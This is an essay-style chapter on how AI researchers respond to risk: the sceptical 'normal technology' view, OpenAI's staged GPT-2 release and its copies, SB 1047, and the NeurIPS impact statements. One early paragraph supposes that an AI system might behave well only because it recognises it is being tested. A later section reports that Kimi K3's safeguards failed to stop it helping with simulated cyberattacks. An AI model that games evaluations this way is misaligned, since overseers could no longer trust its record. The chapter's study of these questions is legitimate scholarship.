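Better capabilities do not settle whether a very capable system would seek power, or whether present harms deserve more attention. They also do not refute the most developed recent version of the sceptical case, "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They accept that AI methods may advance quickly, but they distinguish new methods from useful products, and useful products from widespread adoption. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and companies to take decades to reorganise around AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

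They also deny that intelligence alone gives a system power, because people decide what it may do and can limit its access, monitor it and audit it even if nobody has solved the alignment problem. In their view, a system that took instructions as literally as Bostrom feared would fail at small tasks long before anyone trusted it with large ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position does well on the sorting questions. They deny specific steps of the risk argument, and they expect the same factors to slow both AI's economic benefits and its dangers. A high benchmark score can't refute them, because they never claimed that AI couldn't achieve one.

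There are two good replies. A system might behave well on small tasks because it recognises that people are testing it, in which case a good record would be poor evidence of what it will do with more power. Slow adoption also protects us less if the first important use of AI is to improve AI, because a company doing that in its own laboratory doesn't have to wait for hospitals or courts to change and may face no regulator.

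## GPT-2 and the norm of open publication

The researchers who answered Bostrom were mostly arguing about machines nobody had built. In February 2019 OpenAI, then a small laboratory in San Francisco, announced that it had built a language model, GPT-2, and would not release the full version because people might misuse it. The reaction is evidence of how researchers respond when someone gives up open publication, a practice the profession is proud of, for the sake of safety. It is weaker evidence of whether they believe in catastrophic risk, because OpenAI was worried about fake news and spam rather than extinction.

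### Why machine learning researchers share their work

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and many also post preprints online, which anyone can read for free without waiting for peer review. Colleagues usually expect the code as well, and often the trained model. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford thesis, which draws on 42 interviews with people in the field, compares the code to a biologist's lab notebook. In a typical experiment, researchers change how a model learns and measure whether it does better on standard tests. Other researchers need the code to repeat the experiment, and the best description of a trained model is the model itself, which may consist of billions of numbers.

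Sharing work also benefits the people who do it. Nobody owns the ideas in a conference paper, so researchers gain citations and reputation instead, and employers look for such papers when they hire. Openness also helps people outside the big companies and famous universities. Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, wrote in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that anyone with an internet connection could read the same research as a Stanford professor, copy the code and rent a processor for a few cents an hour.

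In 2018 researchers felt strongly enough about open publication to boycott *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a subscription journal that Springer Nature had announced. The signatories of a statement posted online on 28 April saw "no role for closed access or author-fee publication" in the field's future and promised not to submit papers to the journal, review for it or edit it. Asian Scientist listed LeCun among them. About 3,000 people had signed by 15 May, according to a Science report reproduced in Price's *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal* (2018). The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who promoted the statement, said the aim was to lower barriers for scientists short of money. The field had seen a similar protest in 2001, when the editors of a subscription journal resigned and founded a free one, according to Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal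 about machine learning* (2018).

Signing the boycott carried little career risk, since conferences matter more than journals in machine learning, and the new journal launched anyway. But the boycott is useful evidence that the norm of openness was already strong before anyone proposed limiting it for safety, because the dispute was about money and access, not dangerous research. So a researcher who defended openness in 2019 had not necessarily invented the principle to avoid thinking about risk.

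### OpenAI holds back its largest model

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. Given an opening sentence, this version could continue for a page or more, and on familiar subjects such as Brexit the text was reasonable about half the time.

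On 14 February 2019, OpenAI published *Better language models and their implications*, which warned that people might use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI released a paper and the smallest version of the model but withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. It called this an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that others could copy the model, but hoped to give people time to discuss the problem first.

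Shevlane's interviews add some less public reasons for the decision. A senior member of OpenAI told him about generating fake news on a laptop in an airport, including a story about Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and alarming colleagues with the results. The same person said the decision was also symbolic, because the field would need more cautious habits before it built something really dangerous. OpenAI had also noticed a Google blog post that mentioned generating long, realistic articles, and it wanted to frame the subject first.

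OpenAI then released the model in stages, each time checking how people had used the smaller versions. The first version had 124 million parameters. A version with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*).

By then OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", according to its *GPT-2 1.5B release*. Its partners at Cornell University had asked people how credible the model's text was. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the version already public scored 6.72, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute had trained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output,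 a rate OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone.

The lack of observed misuse is weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI monitored public forums and found some people discussing misuse, but few with plans and none who seemed able to carry them out. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the original announcement had prompted much of this talk, so the warning may have given people ideas. They also admitted they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. The monitoring can't settle whether the model had been harmless all along, as critics could argue, or whether the delay had helped, as OpenAI could argue.

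### The copies

The delay could only work if other people cooperated. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Nobody had yet published a copy of the full model, but two graduate students at Brown University did later that month. Salesforce, a software company, published a slightly larger model in September. Shevlane estimates that staged release kept such a model out of a malicious person's hands for about four to seven months.

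Cost was only a modest obstacle. The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) that training would cost perhaps $50,000, or twice that with some trial and error. The Brown students used about $500,000 of free computing but told Shevlane that they had wasted most of it and that a patient person could do it for under $10,000.

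Several companies chose to cooperate. Hugging Face, which was strongly committed to open source, said it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 Labs held back too, although it thought the fear of fake news was exaggerated.

The most revealing case is Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany who announced in June that he had copied the model and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He told Shevlane that he was a "curious hacker" who distrusted authority, and that OpenAI's secrecy had made the project more tempting. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, called him and explained the potential misuse in detail, which moved him but didn't persuade him. Leahy changed his mind completely after talking to a researcher at MIRI. The researcher said that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that laboratories would one day need time to make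 much more powerful systems safe, and would get it only if colleagues accepted delay without mocking it.

His copy turned out much worse than the original. In *Addendum*, a note to his announcement, he wrote that publishing even this weaker model would undermine his message. His view of himself as a hacker had pushed him towards publishing, but he also did not want to be remembered as the first to break a good norm. So professional self-image can lead to caution as well as openness, depending on what a person's colleagues admire.

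### What the critics said

MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some researchers thought OpenAI's decision was a smart precaution, while others called it a publicity stunt. Some of the critics' objections address the danger much more directly than others.

Many said that the model was not dangerous. Hugh Zhang noticed that in OpenAI's showpiece story about unicorns, the animals had one horn and then four. He thought nobody could misuse such text directly. He also argued that deceptive technologies lose most of their power once people know about them, as happened with Photoshop, so publicity protects people better than secrecy. This is a substantive objection. One reply, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, held that the comparison with Photoshop fails because faking had never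 been so easy and people had never relied so much on social media. A correction to Zhang's essay also weakens his case a little. He had linked to the wrong samples, and the model's ordinary output was much closer to the selected stories than he had thought.

Researchers may also have been judging whether GPT-2's method was new, while the public worried about the text it could produce. One researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 had beaten the previous record on a standard test by only 0.8 points, adding, "So it's dangerous now." Howard agreed that the method contained no great leap, but said every layperson he had spoken to was stunned by the text. Novelty doesn't matter to a propagandist, but experts are used to asking about it, and that habit could explain some of the dismissal without any defensiveness.

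Critics also complained that OpenAI was withholding the model to get attention. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher, called it "a win-win-win for OpenAI" in a tweet quoted by Packt Hub. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* describes how OpenAI briefed selected journalists in advance. OpenAI was also about to start raising money as a partly commercial company. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell found the headline about an AI "too dangerous to release" overwrought, but also thought the model's text was astoundingly humanlike.

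This complaint addresses OpenAI's motives but not the danger. Shevlane found a reason why people made it so readily. A laboratory can only say that its model creates a new danger by saying that the model can do something new, which in science is a claim to credit. University researchers already resented companies for taking more than their share of credit, so almost any warning from a company about its own work would have sounded like boasting.

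Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning professor, accused OpenAI on Twitter of spreading fear and thwarting reproducibility. Hugh Zhang added that people would believe OpenAI because of its reputation, but that other laboratories might make claims nobody could check. Losing reproducibility is a real drawback whether or not the model is dangerous, but it would have to be weighed against the danger, and critics who mentioned only the drawback had not done that.

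Howard raised the best version of the worry about power. The people most likely to run a large disinformation campaign, such as foreign governments, could easily spend $100,000 on their own model, but small organisations that wanted to detect and resist the campaign could not. Withholding the model might therefore deprive defenders of a tool they needed without hindering the worst attackers. Howard still didn't know whether OpenAI should release the model, because releasing it would bring the misuse sooner.

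Finally, some researchers were upset that OpenAI had alarmed the public. One thought that OpenAI was right to withhold the model but wrong to explain the decision to the press. Shevlane connects such reactions to the fear of another AI winter. He also quotes a researcher's plainly defensive response to a warning about lip-reading software and surveillance, which was that people helping speech-impaired patients "will struggle to raise funds". A doctoral student at Cambridge told him that researchers talk about AI risk differently among themselves than in public. We would expect this if they were protecting the field's reputation, but it is only one student's impression.

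### What a survey found

Angry tweets are a poor sample of researchers' views. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, used a better sample. They emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) or ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey between 16 September and 13 October 2019. OpenAI had not yet officially released the full GPT-2, although copies were available.

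Each respondent saw three of seven aspects of research and said how openly researchers should share them. Of those asked, 84% said that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same about the trained model. The rest did not necessarily accept secrecy, because they could also answer that researchers need a very strong reason not to share, or that sharing is encouraged. On average, respondents wanted to encourage sharing of models, code and data but not require it.

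The survey also described a form of review before publication. For work with some chance of causing harm, the senior authors would spend at least an hour discussing the ethics of publishing, and could decide to leave parts out. Among respondents, 59% agreed that research institutions should do this, 20% of them strongly. People who knew more about AI safety, or gave it higher priority, were more likely to agree.

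These answers suggest that the profession doesn't treat every limit as an attack. But an hour's discussion is a small commitment, and it leaves the decision with researchers themselves. The people who replied were also less cited on average than those who didn't, and more likely to work at universities, so the survey may miss some of the field's most powerful members.

### When publishing helps the defenders

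Several groups justified publishing their copies of GPT-2 with an argument from computer security. If attackers will find a weakness anyway, it is better to publish it so that defenders can fix it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that whether this works for AI depends on how many attackers would have got the knowledge without publication, how many can use it once they have it, and whether defenders can find a good solution and get people to adopt it.

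An example with invented numbers shows how these factors interact. Suppose ten gangs want to exploit a flaw in some office software, and five of them can find it on their own. Each gang that knows of the flaw attacks one company a week. If nobody publishes the flaw, there are 5 × 52 = 260 attacks in a year. If a researcher publishes it, all ten gangs learn of it, but the manufacturer repairs the software after two weeks. That makes 10 × 2 = 20 attacks, so publishing prevents 240 attacks.

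Now suppose the same gangs want to phone companies using a fake of the chief executive's voice, as in a real crime that Shevlane and Dafoe mention. If nobody publishes the method, there are again 260 attacks. If someone publishes it, all ten gangs can use it, and there is no software to repair, because the weakness is that people trust voices they recognise. If training employees stops a quarter of the attempts, 10 × 52 × ¾ = 390 attacks succeed, which is more than if the method had not been published.

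In this simple model, publishing helps only if the resulting defence stops a larger share of attacks than the share of attackers who couldn't have found the method alone, which here is half. The ease of copying GPT-2 mattered so much to both sides because even a weak defence would justify publication if nearly every attacker could build a copy on their own.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing will increase misuse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security, because AI tends to exploit habits that society can't easily change. Software that detects fakes is of limited help, since attackers can use it to select the fakes that escape detection. Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else will publish soon anyway. They argue that a researcher should ask which rule the whole field ought to follow, since otherwise everyone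 can use everyone else as an excuse.

However, they compared only the effects on deliberate misuse. They left out the benefits of openness for science, economic growth and public oversight, and said that these could outweigh the harm. When laboratories publish, outsiders can see what they are working on and hold them to account.

These drawbacks became easier to see in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 with a 98-page report that gave no details of the model's size, data or training. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications", in a passage quoted in *Calling it shut on OpenAI* (Schmidt, 2023). Outsiders could not tell how much each reason mattered. This justified the fear that safety could become a respectable excuse for trade secrets, though it doesn't prove that the caution of 2019 was commercially motivated.

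The same month, OpenAI withdrew Codex, a programming model, after giving researchers less than a week to switch to another. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* pointed out that nobody could then repeat the experiments researchers had run on it. William Falcon, the head of the software company Lightning AI, objected to GPT-4 by appealing to researchers' shared values. "Our values are rooted in open source and academia," he said in VentureBeat's *Lightning AI CEO slams OpenAI's GPT-4 paper as masquerading as research* (2023). Openness was clearly part of his professional identity, but he had also lost access to information he could use.

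### SB 1047

After GPT-4 the argument moved to open weights, the release of a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify it. Nobody can reliably take weights back once they are released. When Stability AI tried a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, the weights leaked within 12 days, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes.

In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. Its final version covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million of damage, and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. The bill did not ban open weights, but it would have held the original developer responsible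 for other people's modified versions unless someone had spent more than $10 million on the modification.

Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist behind the image dataset ImageNet, argued in Fortune that the bill would discourage companies from publishing models and so hurt universities, which depend on models they could never afford to train. Andrew Ng objected that lawmakers should regulate harmful uses instead of a general technology, and compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill, as did more than a hundred current and former employees of the leading AI companies, some of which opposed it.

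Li objected to the bill's side effects, which is a fair reason to oppose a law, and the provision about modified versions gave her objection some basis. In making this objection, she didn't deny that a very capable model could help someone cause a disaster. She also had a financial interest, because she had co-founded a start-up whose investors included Andreessen Horowitz, which campaigned against the bill. Ng's distinction works less well for open weights, because a model's developer chooses what it learns and whether strangers can remove its safeguards, while a motor manufacturer can't do much to stop people using its motors in bombs.

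Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because smaller models might be just as dangerous as the ones it covered. That reasoning supports regulating more models, which most of the bill's opponents would have objected to even more.

### Leaving the dangerous parts out

By 2026 the evidence about misuse was much stronger than it had been for GPT-2. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and the public could soon download its weights under what *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* calls a "restrictive license". NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) announced that British and American government institutes had tested the model together. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 11 for the previous best open-weight model and 28.5 for the leading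 American ones, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

A developer could remove material about cyberattacks from the training data instead of relying on safeguards. This would keep much of what researchers value about openness, since anyone could still run, test and build on the model. But much of a model's skill at cyberattacks probably comes from general programming ability, which no company wants to remove. Someone with enough money and expertise could also train the public model on the missing material. And filtering would weaken the model for security researchers as well as attackers.

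### Identity, evidence or being shut out

If researchers resisted limits on publication mainly because openness is part of their identity, they would resist them even where the danger is obvious. Few took that position in the debate over GPT-2. Hugh Zhang, one of the most forceful critics, accepted secrecy for sufficiently destructive technologies and would have accepted a short delay for GPT-2 with a fixed end date. Identity seems to explain the researchers' anger better than their views on limits, since much of the anger was about how OpenAI had spoken to journalists.

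Lack of access to GPT-2 explains more of what researchers did. OpenAI's restrictions were meant to delay copies of the model, but they helped prompt two groups to build their own. Rowan Zellers of the University of Washington wanted to study how to detect machine-written propaganda, but OpenAI offered his group only limited access to a smaller version. So the group built Grover, a model that specialised in fake news, and gave the largest version to researchers who asked by email. The Brown students, who built the other copy, had also wanted to study GPT-2 and had not obtained access.

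Google also had a commercial interest. It gave free computing to Leahy, the Brown students and Zellers's group. One of the students told Shevlane that Google wanted papers showing what its specialised chips could do, but that it had asked the pair to publish their model quietly.

Exclusion doesn't explain everything. If it did, university researchers should insist more strongly on sharing than company researchers do, but Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between them. Evidence about misuse ought to matter too, but it has changed a great deal since 2019 without producing agreement. A University College London survey found that most researchers want advanced models to be open source.

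To tell two of these explanations apart, a laboratory could give secure access to a random half of the researchers who request a model it has withheld, and later ask all of them whether it should publish the weights. Those who mainly minded being shut out would care less about publication once they had access, while those who see openness as part of their profession would keep asking for it.

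## The NeurIPS impact statements and the idea that research is neutral

With GPT-2, one laboratory chose to consider whether its own work could do harm. A year later, NeurIPS required everyone who wanted to publish at its 2020 conference to state their paper's possible effects on society, both good and bad. Some replied that the question of social effects did not apply to them. That might be defensiveness, but it might also be a sincere opinion about where a researcher's job ends.

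### "Only a method"

*Value-neutrality* is the view that research is neither good nor bad in itself, so we can judge only its uses. Machine learning researchers express this view, or something close to it, when they say that their work is only a method, that the user decides what to do with it, that someone else would have published it anyway, or that another team handles the ethics. Oppenheimer and his colleagues took a similar position in 1945 when they said they had no special competence in politics.

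Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues observed in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021) that people rarely argue outright in print that machine learning is neutral. More often they say that long-term effects are too hard to predict, or that social effects lie outside their expertise.

AI could cause a catastrophe even if all of these claims are true. Someone who holds users responsible may still expect some of them to do terrible things. The claims are defensive objections if a researcher uses them to dismiss the argument for AI risk, but not if they are only opinions about who should prevent harm.

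The psychologist Albert Bandura gave an influential account of why such claims are attractive. In his theory of *moral disengagement*, people normally hold back from harming others because they would condemn themselves for it, but they can avoid this self-condemnation by giving the harmful act an innocent name, comparing it with something worse, ignoring its effects, or blaming the victim. They can also shift responsibility to someone else, such as a boss who gave the order, or spread it over a group, the diffusion of responsibility that the bomb project encouraged. Saying "the user decides" shifts responsibility, and saying "another team handles the ethics" spreads it. Saying "someone else would publish it" makes the effects seem smaller because it implies the harm would happen anyway.

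If this is what researchers are doing, value-neutrality protects their self-image, much as the defensiveness hypothesis suggests. But the same claims can also come from how people organise their work. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described *the problem of many hands*, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the results. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. Designers, programmers, managers and the suppliers of older code all contribute to a program, and their combined work may hurt someone although none of them did anything plainly wrong. This can happen even if everyone involved is honest and feels no guilt.

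### From a paper to a factory

Suppose a university researcher publishes a method for recognising what people are doing in a video. Volunteers add it to a free software library, along with a trained model. A company uses the library to build a product that measures how active employees are. A clothing manufacturer installs it and docks the pay of anyone the product marks as idle, including people resting during a fifteen-hour shift.

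| Person | What they can truthfully say | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | "I published a general method and never mentioned factories." | Measure how often the method misreads people at rest, and report it |
| Library volunteer | "Anyone can download the code, and I can't control them." | Keep the researcher's warnings attached to the model |
| Product engineer | "The sales team chooses our customers." | Ask how the customer will use the scores |
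| Factory manager | "The supplier told us the system was accurate." | Check it before using it to set anyone's pay |

All four are telling the truth, and the workers still lose their wages. The manager deserves most of the blame, because he decided to dock their pay. But he may not know how often the system is wrong, and "the user decides" is a poor excuse when the user lacks the information to decide well. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a 2026 analysis of how responsibility passes between suppliers and users, gives three reasons why a user may be unaware of a risk. Suppliers may withhold what they know, probably for commercial reasons, they may not realise that they have created a risk, or the risk may appear only once the components are working together.

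Something like this nearly happened in a case described in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022), which draws on interviews with 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. One interviewee worked for a firm whose client wanted to track the movements of garment workers, which the client called "object tracking". She may have been the only person on her team who looked at the client's footage. It showed people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and she worried that the system would count their breaks as doing nothing. Her team kept putting the project off until the client left.

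In most of the interviews, however, participants readily acknowledged that AI could do harm but nearly always thought preventing it was someone else's job. Those who worked furthest from the final user talked most about neutrality. One compared himself to a man who makes pipe-making equipment and can't stop a customer from using it to make gun barrels. Another had assembled a demonstration translation system from existing parts. He didn't take full responsibility for the underlying software, because he hadn't written it, and he thought whichever client deployed the system would be responsible for biased translations.

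A technical lead whose company made virtual-reality software for the defence industry was glad that programme managers dealt with the customers, because he said this let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". That sounds like moral disengagement, because he seems relieved not to know. The translation engineer doesn't sound like that. Widder and Nafus felt he was stating what he took to be facts rather than excusing himself, and he had begun the interview by apologising that his project was too simple to help them. Other participants had more mundane reasons. One said nobody had given him time at work to think about responsible AI, and some companies handed the ethics paperwork to contractors.

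Widder and Nafus blame much of this on modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that a programmer can use one without knowing how it works inside. Modularity is good engineering, since hardly anyone could keep a whole system in mind, but it also leads people to treat whatever lies outside their own part as somebody else's concern. The same people could see the harm when they stopped thinking as engineers. One dreaded friends asking whether his work on AI helped drones to kill people, because he couldn't honestly say that nobody used AI for that.

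These interviews can't show how common such attitudes are, because there were only 27 and some participants were recruited through personal contacts. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a much larger survey, found that two-thirds of AI researchers wanted to hold the creators of AI systems responsible for their effects, although nearly a quarter of the worries they named were about what users do. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), an earlier study of developers, found that they placed the main responsibility on the user, however responsible they were in other ways. Placing responsibility on users looks more like a convention of the trade than a way for uneasy people to protect themselves.

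### What researchers wrote before anyone asked

Birhane and colleagues studied what machine learning researchers wrote about harm when nobody required them to mention it. They took the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence. Ninety-eight of the papers did not mention any potential harm, one mentioned it briefly, and one discussed it. The 98 included papers on swapping faces in videos and on identifying people in images, whose dangers were already well known.

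The authors mostly recommended their work for its performance (96 papers), its ability to generalise to new data or tasks (89) and its novelty (77). In 68 papers they didn't mention a social need either, so they were probably just writing for colleagues about technical problems. But 32 papers did mention a social need, while only two mentioned a harm. Someone who really believes that researchers shouldn't concern themselves with how their work is used should leave out the good uses as well.

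Commercial interests may have contributed to this imbalance. The share of these papers with an author from a company rose from 24% in the earlier two years to 55% in the later two. But almost none of the papers in either period discussed harm, so company money can't explain which ones did.

Birhane and colleagues chose a small, deliberately unrepresentative sample because they wanted the papers that other researchers admire and imitate. That is a sensible way to study what the profession rewarded.

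### What they wrote when NeurIPS required it

The organisers of the 2020 NeurIPS conference wrote that researchers should consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as the benefits of their work. The impact statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that it was not applicable. Reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of its statement.

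Reviewers could also flag any of the more than 9,000 submissions as ethically worrying, and the conference passed flagged papers with strong technical reviews to a group of ethics advisers. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), the advisers received 13 papers. The conference rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed a problematic dataset.

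For *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They read every statement of 60 words or fewer to decide whether the authors had effectively opted out, and counted 185 that had, or 10%. The rate depended heavily on the subject:

| Main subject of the paper | Opted out |
|---|---|
| Theory | 25% |
| Optimization | 24% |
| Applications | 2% |
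| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% |

The average statement was 169 words long. The shortest were just "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, came with OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. It covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had joined the project mainly to study such questions.

Ashurst and colleagues also counted an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 synonyms of "negative" per statement. This measure is crude, as they admit, because an author can describe a benefit to hospitals without using any word for "positive". But 80% of the statements contained at least one synonym of "negative", which is a very large change from two papers in a hundred, even allowing for the different samples and methods. Researchers had apparently said little about harm before mostly because nobody had asked them to.

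*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) sorts a random sample of 300 of the statements by theme. Bias came up in 24% of them, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10% and jobs in 6%. Efficiency was more common than any of these, at 30%, and those who mentioned it did not always explain why greater efficiency would be good for anyone.

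The versions of neutrality are easy to find in this sample. In 9% of the statements, authors wrote that their work was theoretical and so had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences. In another 10%, authors called their work theoretical but described what it might indirectly lead to. So theorists disagreed about whether the question of consequences applied to them. One group wrote that their method only improved on existing capabilities and was therefore unlikely to help anyone misuse the technology, which resembles the argument that "someone else would publish it".

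In 24% of the statements, authors named somebody who should act to prevent harm. They mentioned companies, policymakers and the people who build finished systems, but also other researchers and sometimes themselves. In another 7%, they recommended action without saying who should take it.

Nanayakkara and colleagues identified eleven kinds of impact in the statements, none of which was about losing control of AI systems. The statements are therefore good evidence of whether researchers will discuss harm at all, but we can learn little from them about what researchers think of catastrophic risk.

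### Two hours or less

In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), who worked at the Canadian company Element AI, describe an anonymous online survey that asked researchers what writing the statements had been like. Of the 50 respondents, 74% had submitted a paper. Most of those had spent less than two hours on the statement, and 84% had written it without help from anyone but their co-authors. More than three-quarters believed that reviewers had ignored it completely.

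Some of the comments were scornful. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," one respondent wrote. Others called the statement a bureaucratic constraint, or another burden on people already overworked. But some said they did not feel qualified to judge the broader impact of their research, and some supporters of the requirement thought the most valuable part was having to think about impact. When Abuhamad and Rheault asked what would have helped, 92% wanted examples of good statements. People who simply resented the question would have had little use for examples, unless they wanted something to copy.

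The survey had 50 volunteers, so none of these percentages is precise. It does suggest an ordinary reason why so many statements were short: authors expected no reward for a good one and no penalty for a bad one.

### What NeurIPS asks for now

The separate statement was compulsory for only one year. In March 2021 NeurIPS (2021) called the statements and the new ethics review "a huge step forward for the community", but replaced the statements with a checklist that also covered matters such as reproducibility. One item was whether the authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society. The organisers explained that authors wanted both more guidance and more flexibility.

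NeurIPS (2026) still requires a checklist but not a section on broader impact. Authors are supposed to consider possible harms and may discuss them anywhere in the paper, but the discussion must fit within the page limit, so it now takes space they could use for results. Under the instructions copied in *paper information checklist*, authors answer each item yes, no or n/a, and the conference rejects papers without the checklist.

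The conference has also adopted a code of ethics that is hard to reconcile with the idea that research is neutral. In it, NeurIPS asks researchers to consider foreseeable situations in which people could use their technology to "harm, injure or kill people", including through side effects and misuse. NeurIPS refuses research whose main purpose is to make weapons more lethal, and wants safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse. The code's list of particular concerns includes surveillance and the environment. It doesn't mention loss of control over AI, although the item on safety is broad enough to include it.

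It is difficult to know how much of this affects what authors do. In 2020 anyone could collect and count the statements, but authors can now discuss harm anywhere in a paper, and a ticked box on a form is very weak evidence of how long someone thought about the question.

### The case for writing "not applicable"

Suppose a mathematician proves that a common training procedure needs fewer steps than anyone realised. Other people might use her result in cancer screening, advertising or missile guidance, or not at all. She can't tell which, and her education hasn't taught her to forecast how societies adopt new technology. If she lists every possible use, the list will apply equally well to most other papers at the conference.

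Some of the actual statements had this problem. Nanayakkara and colleagues quote a group who described the benefits of their work and then added that, like any reinforcement learning method, theirs might have military applications. (Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for success.) This is true, but it doesn't give a reader any reason to treat that paper differently from any other, or any idea what to do. Vague warnings may even make matters worse if they make people think somebody has checked for risks.

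Leaving ethics to a specialist can also be the responsible choice. Widder and Nafus interviewed a man who studied customers' experience of his company's products. Engineers there often filled in the ethics assessments, and he suspected that somebody who talked to customers might do it better. Dividing the work would be fine if the right person did each part.

### Heather Douglas's reply

The philosopher Heather Douglas gave the best-known argument against leaving the question to others in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009). It goes roughly like this:

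1. Everyone has a duty not to be reckless or negligent. Recklessness means going ahead despite an unreasonable risk, and negligence means failing to foresee and reduce such a risk.
2. Scientists could be free of this duty only if somebody else took it over for them.
3. Nobody else can fully take it over, because outsiders rarely understand new research well enough, and those who did would have to supervise scientists so closely that science would lose its freedom.
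4. So scientists must consider the harm they can reasonably foresee, including the harm that would follow if they were wrong.

By "reasonably," Douglas means that scientists need to foresee only what a competent colleague could have foreseen at the time, which answers much of the mathematician's complaint. By that standard, nobody could blame Rutherford for overlooking a uranium bomb in 1933, but they could blame a nuclear physicist who overlooked it in the summer of 1939. The mathematician has done her duty if she thinks about her proof for an hour and finds nothing specific to say, but finding nothing to say wouldn't be acceptable from someone who publishes a better way to put one person's face on another's body.

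Her point about mistakes matters just as much in machine learning. Widder and Nafus interviewed a student who was building software to detect cancer but knew too little about X-ray machines to understand the limits of his data. He could have seen that a wrong result could hurt a patient without forecasting the future of medicine. He could have asked a radiologist, or written down what he didn't know.

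The third step is probably the weakest, because a defender of neutrality can say that companies, regulators and ethics boards have taken over much of the duty since Douglas wrote. But a duty can be handed over only if someone accepts it, and in the interviews people at each point in the chain assumed the duty belonged to someone further along.

Catastrophic risk creates a harder problem for Douglas. If an AI system capable of escaping human control is ever built, it will result from thousands of small improvements, most of them harmless on their own, rather than from a single paper. An author who makes training 1% cheaper can honestly write that the paper makes no noticeable difference to the danger, and so can every other author. Impact statements on individual papers are therefore badly suited to this kind of risk. The duty makes more sense for a laboratory deciding what to build next,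 or for the profession deciding what to encourage.

### Indifference and defensiveness

People can leave the question of harm to someone else without feeling threatened by it, as most of us leave the safety of a bridge to engineers. In 2020, theorists opted out about twelve times as often as people working on applications. If authors had opted out because they felt threatened by the question, we would expect the most opt-outs where the work could most obviously hurt people. The difference is only moderate evidence against defensiveness, because the rules gave theorists an excuse to opt out that the others didn't have. Authors from companies also opted out slightly less often than authors from universities (7% against 11%), although the company figure rests on just eight papers.

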